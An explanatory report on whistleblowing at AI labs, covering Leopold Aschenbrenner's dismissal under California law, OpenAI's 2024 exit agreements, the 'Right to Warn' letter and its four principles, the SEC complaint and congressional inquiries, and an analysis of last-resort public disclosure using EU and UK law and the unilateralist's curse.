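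OpenAI's complaint about his policy conversations is a possible exception. Sections 1101 and 1102 of California's Labor Code forbid employers to control employees' political activities, which courts have read to include supporting a cause as well as a candidate. But Aschenbrenner described his view as a prediction about what governments would do, and OpenAI could argue that discussing a prediction is not political activity.

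### Whether California law protected the memo

To decide whether OpenAI had retaliated against Aschenbrenner for the memo, a court would first have to decide whether the law protected him for sending it. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code probably covers reports to a company's directors, but it protects only reports of a suspected breach of law. Aschenbrenner has described the memo as a warning that security was inadequate, and has not said that it accused OpenAI of breaking any law.

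In 2023, no American statute specifically required AI developers to protect model weights or algorithms from foreign spies. California's data security law applied to personal information. Federal export controls restricted sales of advanced chips to China but did not yet cover the weights of models like OpenAI's. Even if they had, it would be odd to treat a theft as an export by the victim.

The best argument for protection may come from OpenAI's own promises. In July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, including one to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a lawyer could argue that a promise of strong security was deceptive if executives knew the security was poor. A similar argument would apply if OpenAI had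 given investors false assurances. In either case, Aschenbrenner would need to show only that, when he sent the memo, he had reasonable grounds to believe OpenAI had broken the law, though no public evidence shows that he believed this.

The unidentified incident could help Aschenbrenner. For example, if it exposed customers' personal data and OpenAI failed to notify them, a message to directors about it might have disclosed a breach of California law. But he wrote the memo before the incident, so he would probably need a covering note or later email that linked the memo to the incident.

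He might instead rely on the public-policy exception to at-will employment. In California, the policy must rest on a constitutional provision, a statute or a regulation that carries out a statute. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), the state's Supreme Court allowed a claim by an inspector who had objected to shipments of defective aircraft parts. It did so because federal regulations governed the parts' safety. Aschenbrenner would need a comparable rule about AI security, and there does not seem to have been one in 2023.

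The memo was therefore probably unprotected, unless it contained allegations that he has not mentioned. If it was unprotected, OpenAI could have fired him for it openly, and proof that the leak was a pretext would damage the company's reputation but would not win him a retaliation claim under section 1102.5.

### The contributing-factor test

If a court found the memo protected, the rules of proof would favour Aschenbrenner. Under section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, the employee must first show that the protected disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate and independent reasons.

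The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that employees do not have to prove pretext under this test. Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint to the wrong shade so that the company would not have to buy it back from a retailer. He reported this, and PPG later fired him, citing poor performance. A federal trial court ruled against him because he had not shown that the performance complaints were a pretext. When a federal appeals court asked which test applied, the California court said it was the one in section 1102.6. An employer with a genuine complaint about an employee can therefore still lose if the disclosure contributed to the dismissal and the employer cannot prove that it would have fired the employee over the complaint alone.

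At the first step, Aschenbrenner could testify that OpenAI told him the memo was the reason it fired him rather than just warning him. If a jury believed him, that would probably be enough. Without that testimony, his case would be much weaker, because several months passed between the memo and the dismissal, and he angered managers in other ways during that time. OpenAI might argue that it relied on its earlier warning rather than the memo, but this should not help much if it warned him for sending the memo to directors.

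At the second step, OpenAI would have to show that it would have fired Aschenbrenner over the brainstorming document, his answers to investigators or his policy conversations even without the memo. The remark he attributes to the company directly contradicts this. To overcome it, OpenAI would need witnesses who denied the remark, or examples of employees who were fired after sharing similar documents even though they had never written to the board.

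If Izmailov shared something similar and OpenAI dismissed him without an earlier warning, that would support the company's claim that it treats such leaks as grounds for dismissal. If he disclosed something much more damaging, the comparison would not help OpenAI. If other researchers sent safety documents to outsiders and kept their jobs, the company would struggle to meet the higher standard.

Aschenbrenner is not known to have sued, so no court has ruled on his dismissal. Similar questions came up in 2026, when OpenAI fired three researchers over their handling of sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

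### The records that would settle the dispute

Most of the disagreement is about events that should have left written records:

- **The memo, with its dates and any covering message to directors.** These would show whether Aschenbrenner alleged a breach of law, and whether he said anything about employees' nationality.
- **OpenAI's report on the "major security incident", and his employment contract.** The dates would show whether he meant the early-2023 breach and whether he had joined by then.
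- **The written warning.** OpenAI may have objected to the memo's wording, to the fact that he went to the board, or to something he has not mentioned.
- **The request that opened the investigation.** If it named a suspected leak, that would weaken the claim that OpenAI went looking for an excuse. The lawyer's notes would also show what he was asked about loyalty, though legal privilege may protect them.
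- **Both versions of the brainstorming document, with the sharing history.** Readers could compare the line OpenAI objected to with what the company had already published.
- **The confidentiality policy of autumn 2023, and records of how OpenAI treated other staff who shared documents.** Izmailov's file belongs here.
- **The dismissal letter and any notes of the meeting.** These are the likeliest place to find the remark about the memo, or evidence that nobody made it.

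OpenAI holds nearly all of these records, but not every copy. The three outside researchers may still have the document as Aschenbrenner sent it, and directors who received the memo may have kept it. Most of the board changed after November 2023, so some of those directors may no longer have a role at OpenAI. California law also lets former employees inspect personnel records about their performance, which would normally include a written warning. Aschenbrenner could ask for his warning, although he might need OpenAI's permission to publish it.

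## OpenAI's exit agreements and the right-to-warn letter, May to August 2024

OpenAI offered Aschenbrenner equity he had not yet earned if he signed its exit papers. Most departing employees stood to lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox, and within a week OpenAI had withdrawn most of them. On 4 June, a group of current and former staff asked every leading AI developer to go further than OpenAI had.

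### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in "units", which carried a share of the future profits of its for-profit subsidiary. According to Vox, which obtained hundreds of pages of company documents, the separation letter required anyone with vested units to sign a release of claims "within 60 days in order to retain such Units". A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's also contained a non-disparagement agreement and broad confidentiality terms.

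The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the core of Piper's first report on his blog. The agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. It also forbade them to reveal that the agreement existed, so those who signed could not explain their silence, and outsiders might mistake it for approval. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity.

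Some people had far less than 60 days to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer when millions of dollars could be at stake. When one employee asked for another week to study them, a company representative repeated the seven-day deadline. Another employee, who asked for two more weeks, received an email warning that a refusal to sign "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

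The agreement also had a legal weakness. A contract normally binds people only if each side gives something of value, and OpenAI was giving employees permission to keep what they had already earned. OpenAI could have answered that the units were always conditional, because the 60-day rule was in the founding documents of the company that held staff equity. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, later received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable, according to a comment that thezvi reproduced. But employees had a week to decide and could hardly rely on winning that argument in court.

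One former employee refused the first set of papers and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that if he didn't sign, he could not take part in future tender offers, which are arranged sales in which a private company lets staff sell their holdings to investors. For most OpenAI employees, these sales were the only way to turn units into money, so excluding someone could make their units nearly worthless to them even if none were cancelled. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that one such sale in February had valued the company at $86 billion.

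The founding documents gave the company "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a statement quoted by thezvi that under the agreements people signed on joining, they could lose their vested equity if OpenAI fired them for "cause", which included a breach of confidentiality. This put pressure on current employees too, since anyone who leaked could have lost several years' pay as well as their job.

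### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. He had joined hoping that the company would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, but he concluded that it would not. In 2023, he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety". By Kokotajlo's account, Altman said he agreed, but little changed.

Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit papers because he thought the policy was unethical. In a forum thread started by simeon_c, he estimated that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, so his refusal preserved only his freedom to criticise OpenAI. He wrote that he was not yet sure what he wanted to say.

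Vox published Piper's first report on 17 May. The next day, Altman posted that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He called the provision a mistake and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He also said a team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month, and invited former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him.

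Four days later, Piper reported that Altman's signature was on the founding documents, dated 10 April 2023, and that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition. Altman, Kwon and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, answered staff questions about the agreements that day. Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to learn of the terms, but chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. It is harder to believe that Kwon was unaware of the condition, because the letter he signed stated it in plain language. He told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that he was at fault for not catching it much sooner. The drafting history and any emails between executives and the human resources department would show who knew what.

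On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce non-disparagement terms or non-solicitation terms, which bar people from recruiting former colleagues, according to CNBC. Departing employees would no longer have to sign a non-disparagement clause. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees, because OpenAI made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Piper believed that Sutskever had such an agreement.

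The wording of the release caused some confusion. Some people got an email saying that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. Others, including Jeremy Schlatter, who worked there in 2017, got an email that explicitly released them. Schlatter's release did not cover the duty to keep the agreement secret, so he asked for permission before mentioning it in public. Barnes pointed out that her agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties, which left the legal effect of an email unclear. Even so, about half a dozen former employees whom Piper already knew all told her that OpenAI had released them, and she was confident that the company had withdrawn the contract widely.

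OpenAI kept some financial power over former staff. In June, CNBC reported that in at least two tender offers former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. The company could also buy back a former employee's equity at "fair market value" whenever it chose. A spokesperson had told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not "expect that to change". This did not commit OpenAI to keeping the price equal, and former employees could receive the same price while facing a lower limit on sales.

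Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees without charge, wrote that the company had restored Kokotajlo's equity. OpenAI maintained it had never cancelled anyone's equity. Both accounts may be roughly right, because Kokotajlo resigned in April and his 60 days had probably not run out by 23 May.

### Who signed the letter

The thirteen signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* included four current and seven former OpenAI employees. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously.

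| Employer | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | None | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | Neel Nanda (formerly at Anthropic) | None |
| Google DeepMind, former | Ramana Kumar | None |

Nanda was the only current employee of one of the companies to sign by name. He said he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or Anthropic and had signed partly to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, which suggests that they feared retaliation even after the May changes, though they were a small share of the company's staff.

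The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Bengio and Hinton shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and Russell co-wrote a standard textbook on AI.

### The argument of the letter

The signatories began with risks that AI companies acknowledge. They listed deeper inequality, manipulation and misinformation, and the loss of control of autonomous systems, which could end in human extinction. A copy of the letter saved the day after publication includes its references, among them OpenAI's statement that it would operate "as if these risks are existential". The signatories also cited a statement by researchers who study the present harms of AI, such as biased algorithms. Hilton hoped for support from both those researchers and people worried about catastrophe.

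The signatories thought that scientists, policymakers and the public could help reduce these risks, but that companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. Companies also know more than outsiders about what their systems can and cannot do, how well their safeguards work and how likely different kinds of harm are. They had only weak duties to share some of this information with governments, and no duty to share any of it with civil society (groups such as charities, universities and the press). In the United States, the main duty at the time came from an October 2023 executive order that required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the federal government. The signatories did not believe that every company would share the rest voluntarily.

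That left employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the company, which might be the source of the problem. Whistleblower protections mostly covered illegal conduct, and some signatories feared retaliation.

Hilton gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for testing whether a model could cause catastrophic harm. He thought it was thorough, but outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI followed it. If the testers had too little time to do the work properly, they could complain only to the company that had set the deadline. In July, employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety testing of the model GPT-4o to meet a launch date it had set itself, as Grassley (2024) recounted in a letter to Altman.

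Another case supports the argument more strongly, because Microsoft reversed a denial that would probably have stood if an insider had not spoken out. In 2022, the company tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft first denied this, then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and journalists asked questions, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2024).

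### The four principles

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company should not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism of it over risk-related concerns. It should also not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. It should provide a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can take risk-related concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise.
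3. It should support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise risk-related concerns about its technologies with the public or with any of those three recipients, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests have appropriate protection.
4. It should not retaliate against present or past staff who publish confidential risk-related information once other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process to all three recipients once one exists. Until then, staff should remain free to take their concerns to the public.

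The principle on criticism was a direct response to OpenAI's exit agreements. It covers existing agreements as well as new ones, but only protects criticism about risk, so a company could still forbid former staff from disparaging its prices. The word "hindering" is broad, and would seem to rule out excluding critics from tender offers as well as cancelling their units. By June, OpenAI had done much of what this principle requires, but it still had the exception for mutual agreements and had not promised equal access to tender offers.

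Barnes thought that confidentiality agreements restrained people more than non-disparagement agreements did, because they cover any criticism based on something a person saw at work. Companies can also put informal pressure on critics, for example by becoming less willing to collaborate on research or by making life harder for a critic's friends who still work there. A company could therefore give up its non-disparagement agreements and still face little new criticism.

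The anonymous process would deal with concerns that depend on confidential information. Many companies promise hotline callers anonymity, but if the hotline runs on the company's own network, an administrator might be able to trace a report. A "verifiably" anonymous process is one where employees could check for themselves that nobody can identify them. For instance, an outside body might run the service and let security experts inspect how it works. Even then, a report about a test result that only five people saw would narrow the possible sources to those five.

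Each of the three recipients could do something the others could not. The board can stop a launch, but it may be loyal to the chief executive. Regulators have legal powers, but in 2024 no American agency could order a company to withhold a dangerous model. An independent organisation would have no legal powers and could not stop a launch, but its experts could judge whether a frightening result was real. None of these reports would be leaks, because the company would have authorised them.

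OpenAI already had part of such a process. In March 2024 it had opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" where staff could raise concerns about AI safety as well as breaches of law or policy. Amanda Askell of Anthropic said her company had an anonymous hotline for concerns about its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for testing and safeguarding more dangerous models. Both lines were for reporting to the company, and neither Askell nor OpenAI, when it described its line to senators, mentioned an independent organisation that would receive the reports.

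Open criticism would let employees speak publicly under their own names. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, argued that the labs' staff had always been free to discuss the dangers of AI in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they did not share confidential information. Thezvi doubted that confidentiality was the only limit, since current OpenAI employees did not seem to voice criticism as strong as his own. The letter does not define a culture of open criticism, so a lab could easily promise one, and the promise would be hard to enforce.

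The exception for trade secrets is also unclear. Read literally, this principle would let an employee publish confidential risk-related information that is not a trade secret. But the signatories dealt with confidential information separately in their fourth principle, which suggests that they meant this one to cover only opinions and non-confidential information. A company that adopted the principle would need to say which reading it accepted.

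### How the companies replied

Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokeswoman, told the New York Times that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems". She agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and said OpenAI would keep talking to governments and civil society, but the company did not say whether it accepted any of the letter's principles. Google declined to comment.

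Among individual employees, Achiam supported some form of whistleblower protection but called the letter a serious error, mainly because of what it would allow staff to do with confidential information. He predicted that product teams would shut out colleagues who might speak up. Askell disagreed, saying that her own colleagues included her in discussions about launches even though they knew her concerns could delay them.

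Juliette Powell, who teaches the ethics of AI at New York University and has studied employee protests, told TechRepublic that large technology companies were very unlikely to agree to such terms and enforce them. She thought employees' letters achieved little without public support, and that pressuring boards or withholding investment might work better.

### The complaint to the SEC

While the signatories were asking for new promises, one or more anonymous whistleblowers argued that OpenAI's old agreements had broken existing law. They complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission in June, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. They followed up on 1 July with a letter to the commission's chair, Gary Gensler, and the complaint became public on 13 July. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, believes existing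 law protects more AI employees than the June signatories feared.

The complaint relied on an SEC rule that forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the agency about a possible breach of securities law. The whistleblowers made four allegations about OpenAI's agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses contained no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
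- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- Staff had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers whose information leads to a successful case.

The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff waive such payments. OpenAI's changes in May would not necessarily have protected the company. In 2015, the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement, even though KBR had agreed to correct it and the agency knew of no one the statement had silenced. If OpenAI's agreements contained the terms the whistleblowers alleged, the complaint looks strong.

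It could have achieved only part of what the June signatories wanted. The rule protects reports to the SEC about breaches of securities law, such as lies to investors about safety. It would not have directly helped an employee who wanted to report a dangerous model to the public or to an agency with expertise in biological weapons.

OpenAI and the SEC did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's requests for comment for its article *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Kohn told the Washington Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not establish whether the SEC had opened an investigation. No penalty against OpenAI over the agreements is publicly known.

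### Questions from Congress

Five senators, led by Brian Schatz, wrote to Altman on 22 July, and Kwon replied on 31 July. According to a summary by Senator Warren's office, Kwon described the Integrity Line and said that the employee handbook now prohibited retaliation and allowed staff to report to any government agency. He also said that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms of all current and former employees. In May, the company had made an exception for mutual agreements, so either it had since dropped the exception or Kwon's statement was too broad.

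Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had campaigned against restrictive confidentiality agreements for over a decade, wrote to Altman on 1 August. He had already received a copy of the whistleblowers' letter to the SEC, and his staff had twice asked OpenAI for records in July. Grassley asked for answers to three questions by 15 August:

- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive terms from its agreements, and could it supply the new versions?
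- How many employees had asked since 2023 for permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and had the company granted it?
- How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced in that time?

The question about permission would test whether the consent requirement had affected anyone. A list of refused requests would be damaging, but a total of zero would be harder to interpret, because employees who needed the company's permission to report it might have kept quiet.

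A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, sent a longer list with a deadline of 22 August. They asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. They requested copies of the messages that told staff about the changes. They also asked what protected OpenAI from Altman's financial conflicts of interest, including whether anyone had required him to sell investments or stay out of decisions. Finally, they asked whether the employee handbook or a signed contract would prevail if the two conflicted. This was a weakness in OpenAI's reforms, because a handbook that allows reports to the government does little to reassure an employee whose contract forbids them.

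Neither letter was a subpoena, so OpenAI could choose how much to answer. Grassley was the senior Republican on the Senate Budget Committee, but his party was in the minority and he could not compel the company to produce records on his own.

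## Publishing confidential risk information as a last resort

In the summer of 2024, an employee who knew that a lab was about to release a dangerous model might have tried every official channel without success. The fourth principle of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* would let staff in that position publish confidential risk-related information without retaliation from the company.

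This is the letter's only principle that clearly protects people who knowingly break a confidentiality agreement. Thezvi thought it went too far but that the other three should be uncontroversial.

### The rule and its conditions

The principle amounts to a rule in four parts:

1. Nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily.
2. Once an adequate anonymous process exists for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation, staff should use it first.
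3. If the process fails, staff may publish, and the company will not retaliate.
4. As long as no such process exists, staff may go straight to the public.

The signatories wrote that staff should "retain" this freedom to go public, although most of them had signed confidentiality agreements that already denied it.

Staff are free to publish a concern at once if their company has no process for reporting it, but a company that builds a good process can expect to hear of the concern before the public does. According to thezvi, the signatories William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler said the goal was a reporting procedure that staff would actually use. Thezvi added that OpenAI, at least, would probably not create one unless it faced consequences for failing to.

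An adequate process has to reach all three recipients. The OpenAI and Anthropic hotlines apparently did not, so the principle, taken literally, would have let staff at both companies go public as soon as the companies accepted it. A company also cannot create a regulator with the expertise to judge a dangerous model. In written testimony to the Senate that September, Saunders (2024) said that developers must share their test results and called for an independent oversight organisation, which could have received such reports.

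The promise would bind only the company that made it. Other labs could still refuse to hire the employee, and prosecutors could still bring charges if the publication broke a criminal law.

### What the wording leaves open

The letter does not say who decides whether a process is adequate. If the company decides, it can call any hotline adequate. If each employee decides, someone who distrusts every channel can always publish. A court could decide afterwards, or the company and its staff could agree in advance on an outside body to inspect and certify the channel.

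Failure is harder to define. A board that ignores a report has failed to deal with it. But if the directors hire two outside experts who conclude that the employee misread the test, the employee may think the process has failed because the model will still launch, while the directors think it has worked. The signatories are unlikely to have meant that staff may publish whenever the board disagrees with them, since the process would then only delay publication. But a board with a financial stake in the launch could also reject a valid concern in a thorough and courteous reply.

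The signatories set no waiting period either. A company could keep an investigation open until after the launch without ever rejecting the report.

The letter is also unclear about trade secrets. Its third principle, on open criticism, requires "appropriate" protection for them, but the fourth does not mention them. Perhaps the signatories meant to let staff reveal a trade secret when they could not otherwise explain the danger. Or perhaps they meant the earlier exception to carry over, in which case a company could try to block disclosure by classifying its safety test results as trade secrets. That argument would have some basis, since secrecy can give those results economic value.

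The principle also does not require the employee's belief to be reasonable or the danger to be serious. The risks listed in the letter range from deeper inequality to human extinction, and the case for breaking a contract is much stronger when the risk is extinction than when it is inequality.

### Existing rules for going public

European legislators had already dealt with several of these questions. Article 15 of the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, and sections 43G and 43H of Britain's *Employment Rights Act 1996* cover public disclosures. Lee's *DeGeorge's Conditions* quotes the moral conditions that the philosopher Richard De George proposed for engineers who want to go public about an unsafe product. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* describes his framework as the standard one in business ethics. People who find flaws in software also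 have disclosure deadlines, and those of Project Zero, a Google team that examines both Google's and other companies' products, are among the best known.

| Rule | When someone may publish without waiting | How long they must otherwise wait | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter's fourth principle | No adequate anonymous process exists | Until other processes "have failed" | No unnecessary release of confidential information; trade secrets not mentioned |
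| EU directive, Article 15 | They reasonably believe that there may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an authority would be useless or expose them to retaliation | Three months, or up to six for an authority in justified cases | Protection extends to trade secrets if they reasonably believe disclosure is necessary |
| UK act, section 43G | They reasonably believe the employer will retaliate or, where no official body is designated for the problem, will hide evidence | No fixed period, but they must have reported the problem before and publication must be reasonable | Contract terms that forbid a protected disclosure are void |
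| UK act, section 43H | The problem is exceptionally serious and publication is reasonable | None | As for section 43G |
| De George | Never | Until they have exhausted internal channels, including the board | Not mentioned |
| Project Zero (2025 policy) | Never, though the deadline is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw | 90 days | Technical details follow 30 days after a fix that meets the deadline |

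The British act comes closest to what the signatories wanted, because it covers information which tends to show that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so its staff there have had a limited legal right to publish such information for as long as the company has existed. The directive protects only disclosures about breaches of EU law in listed areas such as product safety and public health, and the EU's AI Act has added breaches of its own rules. The directive also counts a technically lawful act as a breach if it defeats the purpose of a rule.

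Under both laws, a court or tribunal judges adequacy afterwards by asking whether the employee's belief was reasonable. Under section 43G, a tribunal must also consider who received the information, how serious the problem was and whether it was likely to continue. If the employee had reported the problem earlier, the tribunal considers what the recipient of that report did or could reasonably have been expected to do. The British sections exclude anyone who publishes for personal gain and require a reasonable belief that the information is substantially true. Employees still can't be certain in advance that they are protected, but these tests are much more definite than a promise that depends on an undefined failure.

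The directive's deadlines would often be too long for an AI launch, because final safety tests may take place only weeks beforehand. An employee who reported to the company and then to an authority could wait more than six months, or more than nine in a complicated case. The exception for imminent danger, which expressly includes a risk of irreversible damage, would therefore matter more. The public release of a dangerous model's weights would be a good example of such a risk, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

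De George's conditions are stricter about internal reporting. The harm must be serious, and the engineer must tell superiors and then exhaust the company's channels. An engineer who meets those conditions may go public, but is obliged to only with documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and strong evidence that publication will prevent the harm. Thezvi preferred to speak of a duty to warn in extreme cases rather than a right. Under De George's test, few employees would have that duty, because they could seldom show that publication would stop a launch.

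That last requirement makes sense if whistleblowing is justified by the harm it prevents. Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing* contrasts this view with Davis's, which focuses on the distribution of guilt. If the justification depends on guilt, an employee who helped build a dangerous model could have a reason to speak even when the company would probably launch it anyway.

Disclosure deadlines for software flaws stop a company from delaying indefinitely, because the finder publishes when time runs out. In 2025, Project Zero began announcing, about a week after each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire, without describing the flaw. AI staff could use a similar early notice. They should be more cautious than software researchers about publishing technical details, because users can install a software fix, but nobody can patch a virus or change a model that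 thousands of people have already downloaded.

A clearer fourth principle could combine parts of these rules. It could protect employees who publish risk information if they reasonably believe that the information is true, that the danger is serious and that publication is necessary, and if a fixed period, such as 30 days, has passed without adequate action. It could waive the waiting period when serious harm might happen sooner, and name an outside arbiter for disputes.

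### Help for attackers and rivals

Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI researcher, objected mainly that disclosing confidential information from a frontier lab, "however well-intentioned, can be outright dangerous". He thought a narrower request, to protect discussion of risk without confidential material, would have been "perfectly sufficient".

People have published dangerous details for good reasons before. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) recount in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* how staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it. They believed that secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny. They accepted that publication might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the bomb, but judged that weakening nuclear secrecy was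 worth that risk.

The Pentagon Papers, which Daniel Ellsberg leaked, revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, but they did not help anyone build a weapon. Much of what an AI employee might want to publish is similar. Knowing that a lab skipped a test or gave regulators a false assurance would be of little help to an attacker. A working method for getting dangerous instructions out of a model is closer to a bomb design, and a model's architecture is similarly sensitive because a rival developer could use it.

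The signatories accepted that staff should avoid unnecessary disclosures, but the letter does not clearly make this a condition of protection. An employee who posted a whole folder of documents online could claim protection for all of it. The EU directive handles this better because it removes liability only if the person had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing the information was necessary to reveal the breach.

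Achiam's narrower alternative would avoid this danger, but it would rule out the disclosures that matter most. Staff could say in general terms that a lab should test its models more carefully, but not that it had skipped a particular test in May, because that fact would be confidential.

### Candour inside the labs

Achiam also thought the letter threatened a "delicate and important trust equilibrium" between the labs and their safety staff, under which staff could warn about AI in public as long as they kept the labs' secrets. He said the fourth principle would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will, based on their own judgement", and called this "obviously crazy". He predicted that product teams would then shut safety researchers out, which would leave the researchers knowing less about the dangers they were meant to prevent.

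Thezvi denied that the letter asked for carte blanche, since staff would have to use an adequate process first, but thought Achiam was partly right about trust. He predicted that the threat of disclosure would do a lot of damage and that no promise not to retaliate would be credible. He preferred an honour system, in which an employee who sees a grave enough danger breaks the rules and takes the consequences. He thought a company might reasonably fire someone who published its secrets, but should not sue them or get other employers to blacklist them.

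The honour system keeps disclosure risky for employees, which should discourage frivolous leaks but also discourages justified ones. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, noted that employees could still fear dismissal and a lawsuit for damages even after OpenAI withdrew its threat to their equity. An employee with few savings may keep quiet about a danger that a wealthier colleague would report.

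Anthropic included Amanda Askell in launch discussions, which is some evidence against Achiam's prediction. But she was describing objections she raised inside the company, and her colleagues trusted her to be reasonable. They might have behaved differently if they had expected her to publish what she heard.

Google DeepMind's London office would be a better place to test the prediction. If a right to publish destroys candour, safety researchers there should have less access to product meetings than similar researchers at American labs. A survey could check this, but the results would be weak evidence if most London staff had never heard of their legal right. Managers could also reduce the risk to candour by telling safety staff about problems early, when there is still time to fix them and little reason to go outside the company.

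### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues give a mathematical reason to worry about staff who act on their own judgement, even if all of them are honest and care only about the common good. When any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, the person who thinks most highly of the action decides, in practice, whether it happens. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone has badly overestimated the benefits. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

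Suppose 20 people at a lab know a secret that nobody should publish, and each independently has a 5% chance of publishing it. The chance that all 20 keep quiet is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one publishes it is about 64%. In general, if N people each independently have a probability p of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

In the paper's model, p comes from honest error. Each person estimates an action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 5% chance of approving an action whose true value is about −1.6. For a less harmful action, with a value of −1, that chance rises to about 16%, and in a group of four the chance that at least one of them acts is roughly half.

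In this model, good actions usually get taken, because most people recognise them and only one person needs to act. But employees also weigh the risk of losing their job and shares, and perhaps of being sued. Each of the 20 might have only a 5% chance of publishing a secret that the public badly needs to know. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is again 64%. If harsher penalties cut each person's chance of publishing to 1%, the chance of a warning falls to 18%. The same penalties would reduce the risk of a mistaken disclosure by the same amount.

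Which effect matters more depends on the share of secrets that someone ought to publish (q), the average benefit of publishing one of those (B), and the average harm of publishing one of the others (H). If staff are equally willing to publish both kinds, raising their willingness from 1% to 5% makes publication of either kind 46 percentage points more likely. That is an improvement only if qB is greater than (1 − q)H. If one secret in ten ought to be published, the average benefit has to be more than nine times the average harm.

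A well-designed rule would make staff more willing to publish only when publication is justified. Suppose conditions on evidence, seriousness and prior reporting kept each person's chance of publishing at 1% for mistaken disclosures and 5% for justified ones. Among 20 people deciding independently, the chance that at least one would publish would then be 18% for a mistaken disclosure and 64% for a justified one. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has published measurements of either rate at an AI lab.

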